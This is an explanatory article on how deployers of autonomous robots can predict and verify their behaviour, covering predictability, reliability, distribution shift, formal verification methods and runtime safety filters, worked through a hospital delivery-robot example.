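# Predicting and verifying the behaviour of autonomous robots: proofs, tests and operating conditions for those who deploy them

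## What it means for a deployer to predict a robot

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, computes an action in software and carries it out without a person stepping in. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and note that most deployed robots still repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. But robots now also move among people, in warehouses and on city streets, and analysts expect makers to ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from some 2,500 in 2024. The deployer has to judge beforehand what such a robot will do in a place its maker may never have seen.

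A hospital might use one robot to carry medicines and linen along a ward corridor at up to 1 metre per second. The robot makes 40 deliveries a day, or 14,600 a year, and must stay at least 0.5 metres away from people. At top speed, it covers that distance in half a second. If a nurse is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the gap closes in about a fifth of a second.

### Who knows what about the robot

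The hospital is the robot's *deployer*, the person or organisation that puts a robot to use on its own site or in its own service. Some laws attach duties to this role. The R15.08 series, the American safety standards for industrial mobile robots, treats the deployer separately from the maker. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Part 1 addresses the manufacturer, Part 2 covers robots adapted to a particular application and site, and Part 3, new in 2026, sets out the user's responsibilities. Under Part 1, according to ANSI's summary, the maker documents a "specified operating environment" and gives safety information to the integrator, the firm that fits the robot into a building, which passes it on to the end user. Much of what a deployer knows about the inside of its robot comes from the maker in this way.

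The maker knows the sensors, the code, the training data and the test record, and can change all of them, but it does not know the corridor where the robot will work. The integrator knows how the robot works with the lifts, doors and fleet software, and can redraw routes or alter settings. The deployer knows the operation and its risks, the peak periods, the payloads and the worries of staff, according to the trade outlet RoboticsTomorrow. A hospital can seldom change the software, but it can move deliveries to a quieter hour, close a corridor to the robot, train the porters or return the robot.

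An operator, such as the porter who supervises the robot on a shift, can see what it is doing now and stop it, but a visitor on crutches knows only what is in view and can change only their own path. *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, from the International Federation of Robotics, gave the scope of R15.08 as places where public access is restricted and the people who may meet the robot can be trained. A hospital corridor is open to the public, and the hospital can't train its visitors, so it has to do some of the predicting for them.

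### Predictability as a relation

*Predictability* is how well a specified person, with specified information, can foresee what a robot will do under specified conditions. The same robot may become easier or harder to predict if the person, their information, the conditions or the question about its behaviour changes. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) reach a similar view in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. They hold that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, because it depends on people's capacity to understand the system and on the character of the environment.

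*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this dependence into a formula. For a system that carries no memory from one task to the next, the paper's definition of unpredictability amounts to

$$U(F)=\min_{f\in F}\ \operatorname{mean}\big[S(f(x),v)\big]$$

Here $x$ describes one use of the robot: the task (a delivery, with its hour, route and traffic), the system and the user. $v$ is the outcome, for instance whether the tray arrives. $f$ is a method that turns $x$ into a probabilistic forecast, and $S$ is a penalty that grows with the forecast's error. The mean is taken over the robot's likely uses and their outcomes. $F$ is the set of forecasting methods available with a given amount of data, time or computing power. The formula gives the error that remains when the best method in $F$ is used. A maker with ten thousand hours of logs and a ward manager with a leaflet have different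 sets $F$, so they face different amounts of unpredictability in the same robot.

### Four questions

A deployer who asks "what will it do?" may want any of four things.

1. How often will the robot fail? Of 14,600 deliveries a year, how many will end with a porter fetching the tray?
2. What will it never do? The hospital may want assurance that the robot will not exceed 1 metre per second, or drive to within 0.5 metres of a person.
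3. What will it do next? The robot and a bed are approaching the same doorway, and the porter pushing the bed needs to know which will go first.
4. In which circumstances will it fail? Candidates are wet floors, glass doors and the lift lobby at visiting time.

An answer to one of these questions is a poor substitute for an answer to another. A proof that the robot keeps its distance doesn't show that it will deliver any linen, because a robot that never leaves its dock in an empty room also keeps its distance. A porter who can read the robot's turn signals may not know how often it fails in a year.

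The military literature divides predictability slightly differently. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, separates technical predictability, which is whether a system performs in use as it did in testing, from operational predictability, which is whether people can anticipate its individual actions. Technical predictability mainly concerns how often the hospital's robot will fail, and operational predictability what it will do next. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), distinguishes knowing the process by which a system works (predictability in a narrow sense) from knowing the outcome of using it (the broad sense). Its example is the landmine, which may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, although nobody can tell who will set it off or when. The corridor robot presents a milder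 version of this problem, since the hospital may be certain that it stops for people and still not know whether the seven o'clock antibiotics will be on time, because that depends on who is standing in the corridor.

To describe when a robot fails, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a *validity envelope*, the largest set of conditions in which expected performance stays above one threshold and forecast error stays below another. A robot with many weaknesses can still be useful if its deployer knows where the envelope ends.

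### Reliability, and other things that predictability is not

*Reliability* is how often a robot does its task correctly, whether or not anyone could foresee the failures. Rachman and colleagues illustrate its importance with a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, and so makes 100 mistakes a day. Suppose the hospital's robot makes those 10,000 movements over 40 deliveries, or 250 per delivery. If errors were independent, each delivery would have about an 8% chance (0.99 to the power of 250) of being free of mistakes, so about three of the day's 40 would be. If instead all 100 errors happened at one awkward lift door, the robot would still act as intended 99% of the time, but most deliveries could be free of mistakes and the hospital could send the robot another way. Rachman and colleagues move directly from the need for reliability to the need for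 people to predict a robot's behaviour, but nobody can work out from the percentage alone where the mistakes will happen.

A delivery robot that always stops in rain is unreliable but easy to predict. Suppose it rains on one trip in ten, and a second robot fails at random on one trip in ten. Someone who knows only these averages will forecast a 0.9 chance of success for every trip by either robot. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 per trip. Someone who also checks whether it is raining can forecast the first robot without error, but their penalty for the second stays at 0.09 no matter what else they observe. Predictability is of no use to a hospital if the robot doesn't also perform well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, and therefore looks for a balance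 between predictability and performance.

A deterministic robot produces the same output whenever it starts in the same internal state and receives the same input. *Predictability* (2018), a web page on real-time computing, criticises its field for often treating "predictable" and "deterministic" as synonyms, and places determinism at the far end of a scale of predictability. That is right for an ideal forecaster with unlimited resources, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* adds that finding the perfect forecaster is intractable in practice, even where one exists. The robot's camera will hardly ever receive exactly the same image twice, so the porter gains little from knowing that identical images would lead to identical moves. Randomness may also do no harm. If a robot chooses at random between two equally good routes, it will still arrive, even though the porter can't predict its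 next turn.

Explanations may help people predict a robot, but an explanation of a failure comes too late to prevent that failure. There is also some evidence that explanations can mislead people about how well they can predict a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and varied both the explanations and the amount of randomness. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt without improving or worsening people's predictions. More randomness made the predictions worse, but the program felt just as predictable. Still, people who rated the program as more predictable tended to predict it better. A text classifier is very different from a robot, but a hospital would do well to test its staff's predictions before treating their confidence as evidence.

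Predictability is also distinct from safety. A robot that clips the footrest of every wheelchair it passes is predictable but dangerous, while a light, padded robot may wander unpredictably without hurting anyone. Predictability still helps with safety in practice, because a deployer can guard against a danger that it foresees.

*Verification* checks that a system meets its written requirements, while *validation* checks that the requirements and the system fit what users need in the real setting. (Usage varies. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, reserve "verification" for a compelling argument that a system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances, and use "testing" for observing the system under several conditions to look for defects.) Suppose the hospital's corridor is 2 metres wide,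 the robot 0.6 metres and a bed 1 metre. With the required half-metre between them, the robot and bed need 2.1 metres, so the robot cannot let a bed pass and backs away from every one it meets. It satisfies its written requirement but blocks the ward, so it would pass verification and fail validation. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, include such cases in their account of predictability, in which a system free of design errors may still produce outcomes that are formally correct, unwanted and impossible to foresee at the time of deployment.

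### Why robots are hard to foresee

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI, whose failures can depend on context and be hard to anticipate. Part of that context is the environment, which the designers did not know when they built the machine. In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) asks what a robot will do if it meets round obstacles while travelling between two places and its designers never modelled obstacles. It may misjudge the object, choose a bad response, steer badly or fail to carry out a good plan. Software testing will catch some of these errors, but the rest depend on surroundings that the tester has little control over.

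Many robots also run on a learned *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions. Schiaffonati explains that, traditionally, a designer writes the model that the program uses. With machine learning, the designer picks a family of models, often neural networks, and an algorithm sets the details from data, so even the designer cannot fully understand why the result behaves as it does. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in the input may produce wildly different outputs, and nobody can test every condition. The US defence department's testing manual, *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), concludes that performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

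A robot may behave consistently and still surprise its deployer because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions it was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Suppose the robot completes 99.5% of deliveries by day and 90% at night, when the lights are low. A maker who runs 95% of the trials by day will correctly measure a success rate of about 99%. A hospital that sends half its deliveries at night will see a rate of about 94.8%. That means two failures a day, when the hospital would have expected fewer than one every other day from the maker's figure.

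The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a robot behaves in a simulator and in the physical world. Developers rely on simulators because trial and error with real robots is slow and causes damage. Schiaffonati points out that a flying robot cannot survive many collisions, and adds that people often cannot explain why some simulated results carry over to reality. One wrong value in the simulator may be enough to cause a gap. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared in the simulator stops from full speed in 0.5 metres. If a damp floor cuts the braking to 0.7, the robot needs 0.71 metres and uses up the clearance it should keep from the person ahead.

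### Is the uncertainty severe?

Schiaffonati concludes from these difficulties that robot behaviour is often subject to *severe* uncertainty, which is incomplete knowledge that people have trouble expressing even as a probability. A complex machine has to work in an environment that nobody knew in advance, and laboratories and simulators reproduce field conditions poorly. In many cases, she argues, exact knowledge comes only from experiments in the place of use. She calls these experiments explorative: no well-formed theory guides them, the designers often test their own machines, and the conditions can be controlled only partly and late in the process. Her main example is a team of robots searching a building for victims after a gas leak. One configuration has long-range sensors and communication but is slow, while the other is fast but senses only at short range. She argues that rescuers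 cannot choose between them beforehand because no framework exists for predicting how each will perform.

A robot is easier to predict in a hospital corridor than in a damaged building. Schiaffonati similarly contrasts search and rescue with industrial settings, where people control the sources of uncertainty. The hospital's robot repeatedly runs the same few routes, and after a month the hospital has records of 1,200 deliveries. As long as the ward, the traffic and the software stay much the same, the uncertainty is ordinary, and the observed failure rate is a fair basis for estimating the probability that a delivery will fail.

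Her remedy also seems to depend on more regularity than she allows for in her argument. She recommends introducing robots gradually, first in small buildings without victims, then in larger and harder ones. This reduces risk only if a robot's behaviour in the small building is evidence of how it will behave in the large one, and if it is, people can estimate at least roughly how likely the next step is to go well. She also mentions that researchers have begun to develop methods for estimating a robot's performance in a setting it has not yet entered. Some of the uncertainty may therefore come from a lack of methods, though she insists that some is intrinsic to places nobody controls.

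Her last point is hard to answer. A month of routine deliveries gives no frequencies for fire evacuations, burst pipes or overnight software updates. UNIDIR, announcing a later report by Holland Michel, uses "known unknowns" for failures that are bound to happen but that nobody can anticipate. Some limits, however, don't depend on probabilities. If a governor on the wheels caps the robot at 1 metre per second, it will not drive more than 10 metres in ten seconds, even during an evacuation. How serious the problem is therefore depends on the question and the conditions. It is slight when predicting the failure rate on an ordinary weekday, and greatest when predicting the circumstances of failure, because somebody has to think of a circumstance, or live through it, before it can go on the list.

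### Three ways to support a prediction

Deployers can draw on three kinds of support. A *formal guarantee* is a mathematical proof that, under listed assumptions, a model of the robot meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what the robot must or must not do. An *empirical test of margins* measures how far present conditions or behaviour are from the point where the robot fails. *Operating conditions* are the circumstances in which the maker intends the robot to work, and they help a deployer to the extent that people on site can check them.

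## Proving properties of a robot before it is deployed

A formal guarantee starts from a specification, for instance that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. An engineer then builds a model, a mathematical description of how the robot and the people around it can move, and lists its assumptions, such as that the brakes slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second squared and that nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second. The proof, usually done by software with some human help, shows that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification. The real robot is therefore guaranteed to meet the specification only if it and its surroundings behave as the model and the assumptions describe.

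A month of trial deliveries will test the hospital's robot at thousands of combinations of speed, distance and direction, while a proof covers every combination in the model, even if there are infinitely many. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) draw this contrast in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They add that verification can show that a model contains no violations, but not that the model is realistic.

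### Writing the requirement as a formula

A proof needs a statement with only one meaning. "Do not hit anyone" leaves unclear whether a light touch counts, or whether the rule covers a visitor who walks into a parked robot. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two languages researchers use to write unambiguous statements.

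*Linear temporal logic* works with propositions, which are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is carrying a tray". It joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and adds operators for time: next (○), eventually (◇), always (□) and until (U). The hospital's requirement that every tray reaches its ward becomes

$$\square\,(\mathit{loaded}\Rightarrow\lozenge\,\mathit{delivered})$$

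The formula requires that whenever the robot is loaded, "delivered" is true at that moment or a later one. It sets no deadline, so a tray delivered a week later still satisfies it.

*Signal temporal logic* replaces the propositions with comparisons between a measured quantity and a threshold, and gives each operator a time interval. For a ten-minute delivery, the half-metre requirement reads

$$\square_{[0,600]}\,(d\ge 0.5)$$

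where $d$ is the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person and the times are in seconds. Put this way, the requirement turns out to be impossible to guarantee, because a visitor can walk up to a parked robot and make the formula false. The robot controls the gap only by how it drives, so a more realistic requirement is

$$\square_{[0,600]}\,(v>0\Rightarrow d\ge 0.5)$$

with $v$ for the robot's speed. (Signal temporal logic also yields a number for how far a run stays from a violation, which engineers use to measure margins.)

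### Checking every choice of a decision-making program

*Model checking* checks every possible execution of a system with separate, countable states against the specification. It either confirms that they all comply or returns one that does not. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply it to the part of a robot that makes the high-level choices. They assume a layered design, in which continuous control handles steering and speed while a separate program, the *agent*, picks goals and plans. In the hospital, the control layer would keep the robot in its lane, and the agent would decide whether to enter the lift, wait for the next one or call a porter.

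This separation is what makes the check feasible. An agent seldom uses exact sensor readings. It receives yes-or-no alerts, such as "lift door open", so it has a limited set of situations to deal with. Its program consists of *beliefs* (stored information about itself and its surroundings, which may be wrong), goals, and plans for reaching them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers model the agent's behaviour and describe its inputs and outputs.
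2. A model checker called AJPF runs the agent's program in an unrestricted environment. Wherever a piece of information might arrive, the checker follows one execution in which it arrives and another in which it does not. With ten such inputs, there are 1,024 combinations at a single step.
3. Engineers add facts about the rest of the system, which they have established by other means, and derive conclusions about the whole robot.
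4. If the agent changes, they redo the first step. If they learn more about the environment, they revise the third.

In one example, a robot searches for survivors after an earthquake. Fisher and colleagues verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. This result holds even if the sensors miss a survivor under rubble, because it concerns only the robot's beliefs. To conclude that the area really is empty, engineers must also assume that the sensors detect people accurately.

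So the proof covers the agent's choices given its beliefs, and other methods must cover the effects of those choices in the world. Fisher and colleagues defend this restriction on two grounds. They argue that nobody can model the real world precisely, and that people judge one another in a similar way, counting someone as acting safely if they competently choose the safest option on the information they have. The second argument is more persuasive for assigning blame than for protecting patients. Suppose the hospital has a proof that its robot never enters a lift that it believes to be occupied. If the robot meets 20 occupied lifts a day and its sensors miss the occupant one time in a thousand, it will still drive into an occupied lift about seven times a year. The hospital needs the sensors' error rate as well as the proof, and the paper accordingly treats the accuracy of beliefs as a separate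 analysis.

A failed proof can also reveal a fault. In a satellite example, the agent had to repair a thruster and return to its path. When Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that it would always return, they found that a new order arriving during the repair could make it try to move to two places at once. A hospital robot that receives an urgent request while recovering from a blocked corridor might have the same kind of fault, and a few weeks of trials could easily miss it.

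### Proving that a moving robot stops in time

A model checker cannot list every position and speed of a moving robot. *Theorem proving* represents them with symbols and reasons about them using algebra, so one proof covers all values. Mitsch and colleagues apply it to a wheeled robot that steers with the dynamic window algorithm, a common method that considers only curves on which the robot can stop before the nearest obstacle.

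Their model alternates between decisions and motion. The robot has speed $v$, maximum acceleration $A$ and minimum braking $b$, and at most $\varepsilon$ seconds pass between one decision and the next. It may brake at any time. It may accelerate along a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle exceeds a required clearance. A person may move in any direction and change direction at every decision, but never faster than $V$. The required clearance is

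$$D=v\varepsilon+\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\frac{u^2}{2b}+V\left(\varepsilon+\frac{u}{b}\right)$$

where $u=v+A\varepsilon$ is the speed the robot reaches if it accelerates for a whole cycle. The first two terms are the distance it travels in that cycle, the third is its braking distance, and the last is how far the person can walk before it stops.

Suppose the corridor robot is moving at 1 metre per second, can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared, and has a control cycle of 0.1 seconds, while a person nearby walks at up to 1.5 metres per second. In the worst case, the robot has just decided to accelerate when the person turns towards it. During the next 0.1 seconds it travels 0.105 metres and reaches 1.1 metres per second. It then brakes for 1.1 seconds and travels another 0.605 metres, for a total of 0.71 metres. In those 1.2 seconds the person covers 1.8 metres. The robot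 therefore needs a clearance of 2.51 metres, more than two thirds of which is due to the person's walking. For a fixed obstacle, 0.71 metres is enough.

The proof that this clearance suffices rests on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no decision or movement can make false. Here the invariant is that, while the robot is moving, the gap is larger than

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}+V\frac{v}{b}$$

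The required gap is the distance the robot needs to stop plus the distance the person can walk in that time. If the robot brakes for $t$ seconds, it moves $vt-bt^2/2$ and the person moves at most $Vt$, so the gap shrinks by at most the sum of the two. The robot's speed is then $v-bt$, which lowers the required gap by exactly that sum, so the invariant still holds. It also holds when the robot accelerates, because the robot does so only when the gap exceeds $D$, and $D$ is large enough that the invariant will still be true a full cycle later. Mitsch and colleagues proved this, including for curved paths, in the theorem prover KeYmaera. They supplied the invariants by hand, and the software completed about 85% of the steps automatically.

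This establishes *passive safety*, which means that if the robot and a person come into contact, the robot is at rest. A person can still walk into the robot, and the robot may stop in a doorway where a porter with a heavy bed can't avoid it. The paper's stronger notion, *passive friendly safety*, also leaves the other party room to stop. This adds $V^2/(2b_o)+\tau V$ to the clearance, where $b_o$ is how hard the other party can brake and $\tau$ is their reaction time. If a porter needs half a second to react and slows a bed at 1.5 metres per second squared, the clearance grows by 1.5 metres, to about 4 metres. The passive safety theorem guarantees only that the gap stays above zero while the robot moves, so to keep its half-metre gap, the hospital would have to treat each person as half a metre larger all round and require a clearance of 3.01 metres.

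The formula also gives the highest safe speed for a given gap. With a walking person 1 metre away, the robot may accelerate only if it is travelling at less than about 0.37 metres per second. The corridor is 2 metres wide, so the robot cannot gain the clearance by moving aside, and at visiting time it will often move very slowly or stop. This behaviour can be predicted, but it may delay the antibiotics. A less cautious version of the theorem uses the acceleration the robot chooses instead of the maximum. For a robot holding a steady 1 metre per second, this reduces the clearance from 2.51 to 2.25 metres.

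Passive safety doesn't guarantee that a robot will deliver the linen, so Mitsch and colleagues prove progress separately. On a clear, straight route, a robot with suitable starting conditions always reaches its waypoint in the time it takes to speed up, cover the distance and stop, plus one control cycle. For 30 metres of corridor at 1 metre per second, that comes to 32.1 seconds. They also prove that the robot can cross an intersection with one moving obstacle, but the proof assumes that the obstacle never stops. A hospital can't make that assumption, because visitors may stop to chat at a junction.

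### Computing where the robot can end up

*Reachability analysis* calculates the set of states that a system can get into. A forward calculation follows every possible motion from a range of starting states. If a robot starts within 5 centimetres of a mark and drives towards a glass door 3 metres beyond it at between 0.9 and 1 metre per second, after two seconds it is between 1.75 and 2.05 metres past the mark and cannot have reached the door. For realistic systems, software computes a set that encloses the true one. If this enclosure contains no dangerous states, the robot is safe over the period analysed. If it does contain one, the robot may be able to reach that state, or the enclosure may be too loose. Manganaris and colleagues explain that in early tools for neural networks this looseness compounded quickly.

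A backward calculation starts from the dangerous states and finds every state from which the system could reach them. It is more useful for a robot that may start anywhere, because it separates the states in which safety is still assured from those in which it is not. On a straight line, if a person walks towards the robot as fast as possible, the robot can no longer stop in time once the gap is no larger than the expression in the stopping-distance invariant. At 1 metre per second, that gap is 2 metres.

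Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a widely used backward method, treats the problem as a game between the robot's controller and the worst possible disturbance, and traditionally solves it on a grid. With 100 values for each quantity, a robot described by two quantities needs 10,000 grid points, and one described by six needs a trillion. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solution for larger systems, but this gives up some of the method's certainty.

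### Putting probabilities into the model

None of this tells the hospital how many trays a year its porters will have to fetch. For that, the model needs probabilities. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, represent a robot as a *Markov chain*, a finite set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. A specification then puts a limit on a probability. For example,

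$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\lozenge\,\mathit{failed}]$$

requires that the chance of ever reaching the state "failed" is at most 5%, and a program such as PRISM computes the actual figure.

Suppose that the hospital's robot, when driving, completes its delivery with probability 0.9 and gets blocked with probability 0.1. Once blocked, it gives up and calls a porter with probability $q$, and otherwise starts driving again. The chance $f$ that a delivery ends with a porter satisfies $f=0.1\,(q+(1-q)f)$, so

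$$f=\frac{0.1q}{0.9+0.1q}$$

If $q$ is 0.2, about 2.2% of deliveries fail, or 317 of the year's 14,600, so the robot meets the 5% limit. In Zhao and colleagues' method, software derives such a formula once, before the mission, and the robot then inserts new values as data come in.

But the hospital doesn't know $q$ exactly. If $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the failure probability is between 1.1% and 3.2%, or 160 to 471 failed deliveries a year. The robot meets the limit at both ends of this range, but the porters' workload could vary threefold, which a single estimate of $q$ would not show.

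Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, learn such intervals from prior opinion and observation. Their model uses rates, the number of events per unit of time. If experts believe that the rate is $\lambda_0$ and give that belief the weight of $t_0$ hours of observation, then after $n$ events in $t$ hours the estimate is

$$\lambda=\frac{t_0\lambda_0+n}{t_0+t}$$

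The experts may give ranges for $\lambda_0$ and $t_0$, and the method finds the lowest and highest estimates that the ranges allow. Suppose the ward's staff expect between 0.5 and 1 blockage per hour of driving ($\lambda_0$) and give this belief the same weight as 10 to 20 hours of observation ($t_0$). After 60 blockages in 100 hours, the estimated rate is between 0.58 and 0.67 per hour. After 200 blockages in the same 100 hours, it would be between 1.75 and 1.91, an interval nearly twice as wide, because the observed rate is well above what the staff expected.

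When an event such as a serious collision has never been observed, the estimate of its rate depends heavily on prior opinion, and few experts can justify a complete probability distribution. Zhao and colleagues ask them only for partial statements, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some threshold, and compute bounds on the rate that hold for every distribution consistent with those statements. A model checker then uses these bounds to compute an interval for each property of interest.

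A simulation tested the method on an underwater robot that had to inspect six mooring chains at a wind farm and clean them if necessary. The chance of catastrophic damage could not exceed 5%, and the robot had to finish on its remaining energy. Before each cleaning attempt, it checked which plans for the rest of the mission met these requirements. At the third chain, every plan did at first. After one failed attempt plan 1 no longer did, and after a second only plans 4 to 8 still did. The robot chose one of these and cleaned the chain on its third try.

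The Markov assumption can fail in a hospital. In the corridor example, the model gives the robot the same chance of getting through on the fifth attempt as on the first. If a broken-down bed is blocking the corridor, it will still be there on the fifth attempt, so the robot could fail more often than the model predicts. An interval for $q$ cannot correct this, because the error is in the structure of the model.

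### What researchers can prove about learned policies

The corridor theorem works because a person can write down the rule by which the robot decides to accelerate. A learned policy may be a neural network with no such rule, and the first obstacle to verifying it is the network's size. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many of today's verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, in which signals pass straight from input to output, with simple piecewise-linear units. Some tools also handle networks for images or sequences. But the most capable robot policies increasingly rely on transformers and diffusion models, which researchers have made only initial attempts to verify. Methods that propagate sets of states through a network have mostly been shown to work on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

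How far ahead a guarantee extends depends on the method. A forward reachability calculation covers only the period computed, and errors can build up over that period. A *barrier function* can cover an unlimited time. It is a function of the robot's state that is negative in a safe region and meets conditions that ensure the robot cannot move from states where it is negative to states where it is positive. A related tool, the Lyapunov function, shows that a system will eventually settle at a target. Researchers often train a second neural network as the barrier, but training checks the conditions only on a finite set of examples, so they may fail at states between those examples. Some methods therefore pass the trained function to a solver, which either confirms that the conditions hold or finds a counterexample to train on. For long tasks in uncertain surroundings, Manganaris and colleagues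 consider checks during operation the most feasible approach, though these may give only probabilistic guarantees over short periods.

The properties are mostly simple: reach one region, avoid another, stay inside a safe set or settle at a target. A few methods handle wider classes of properties written in signal temporal logic. A hospital might hope for a proof that, in a simplified model, the robot reaches the ward without entering a forbidden area. Current methods can't prove that it will give way politely to anyone who looks unsteady, partly because nobody has a formula for that behaviour.

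*Falsification* places fewer requirements on the network. It searches for a starting state from which the robot violates its specification. Finding one proves that the model can violate the specification, but a search can miss such states. A maker who reports that a search found no failures has therefore run a thorough test but has not guaranteed that the robot meets its specification.

"Verified" can also refer to claims of very different scope. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of checking robot policies. It distinguishes a certificate that holds for all possible trajectories from a reachability check on one proposed trajectory and from a check that a plan is physically possible. Only the certificate gives the hospital advance information about everything the policy might do. The other two can reject a bad proposal, but they don't show how often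 the policy will make one.

Engineers can prove that a robot keeps a safe distance without analysing its network. The stopping-distance theorem applies to any planner, learned or otherwise, as long as a safety filter checks each of the planner's decisions against the required clearance. The proof then covers the clearance but not how well the network does its task.

### Does a proof about a model tell a hospital anything?

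The main objection to formal guarantees is that they are about a model, so the model's errors carry over to them. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem inherent in most, if not all, formal verification, and worse for autonomous robots in changing surroundings than for conventional systems.

An error can enter before anyone models the robot. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, points out that a plan can satisfy a specification even when the specification misrepresents the instruction. Suppose a nurse asks the robot to take linen to Ward 4 but keep out of the waiting room. The correct formula is

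$$\lozenge\,\mathit{ward4}\;\wedge\;\square\,\neg\mathit{waiting\_room}$$

If a language model drops the second half, the planner may choose the shortest route, through the waiting room, and a verifier will correctly confirm that the plan meets its specification. Even if the formula is right, the robot may attach it to the wrong object, such as the other of two blue trolleys. Quartey addresses these errors by showing people the requirements and the objects the robot has picked out, so that they can check its interpretation separately from its plan, though this helps only if the nurse can read what the robot displays.

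The model of the robot can also be wrong. On a damp floor that cuts braking to 0.7 metres per second squared, a robot that still keeps a clearance of 2.51 metres could be moving at about 0.4 metres per second when the person reaches it. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this floor because it assumes stronger braking.

Defenders of formal methods reply that a proof at least puts its assumptions in writing, where people can check them. The stopping-distance formula also shows how much each assumption matters. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the clearance the robot would then need.

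| Change from the original assumptions | Clearance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.51 m |
| The robot misjudges its own position by up to 0.2 m | 2.71 m |
| A damp floor cuts braking to 0.7 m/s² | 3.48 m |
| The control cycle takes 0.3 s | 3.59 m |
| A nurse runs at 3 m/s | 4.31 m |

A hospital can use such a list to time people in the corridor, run a braking test on a freshly cleaned floor and ask the maker for the longest control cycle on record. A video of a hundred successful runs doesn't provide a comparable list of things to measure. Mitsch and colleagues also derive monitors from their proofs. These monitors compare successive sensor readings with what the model allows and stop the robot when the readings don't fit.

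The reply is convincing for the assumptions on the list if somebody checks them in the right place. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared on a level floor may brake at only about half that rate going down a 1-in-20 ramp, if its brakes can't compensate for gravity. The list requires the hospital to measure braking, but not specifically on the ramp.

It is less convincing for assumptions built into the model but not stated as numbers. In the basic corridor model, the controller receives the true position of every obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues extend the model to cover errors in the robot's own position and speed, and obstacles outside its field of view, but leave errors in measuring distance for later work. If a laser scanner's beam passes through a glass door, the robot will calculate its clearance from the wall behind the door. The hospital could not discover this problem from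 the values of $v$, $b$ or $V$ in the formula. Someone has to know that laser scanners have trouble with glass and that there is a glass door on the route.

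## Limiting a robot's actions while it runs

The stopping-distance theorem covers a robot with a learned policy only if a *safety filter* checks each of the policy's commands. The filter is a small, verified program that sits between the neural network and the wheels and overrides any command that would break a limit. Engineers call the wider practice *runtime assurance*.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 incident in which a student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system's designers had to predict when the jet could still recover, but not what the pilot would do.

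Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller, because the guarantee doesn't depend on it. A limit on how fast the robot may approach people therefore still applies after an update to the network, as long as the filter, brakes and sensors stay the same.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* consists of a complex controller, a safe controller and a switching rule. The complex controller, which may be a learned policy, performs the robot's task. The safe controller is simple enough to verify and often does little more than stop the robot. At every control cycle, the switching rule selects which of the two controls the robot. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed this design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems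 and for updating control software while it runs. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that builds on a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a rule for switching between a complex controller and a safe one. The complex controller runs for one more cycle if the machine would stay within its limits both during that cycle and with the safe controller in charge afterwards. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over at once.

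In the hospital, the safe controller might brake at 1 metre per second squared. The robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards a person who is standing still, with a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. It would travel 0.1 metres in one more cycle and another 0.5 metres while braking, so the network keeps control only while the person is at least 1.1 metres away. Once the person is closer than that, the safe controller brakes and the robot stops between 0.5 and 0.6 metres from the person. The hospital can calculate these distances without knowing anything about the network.

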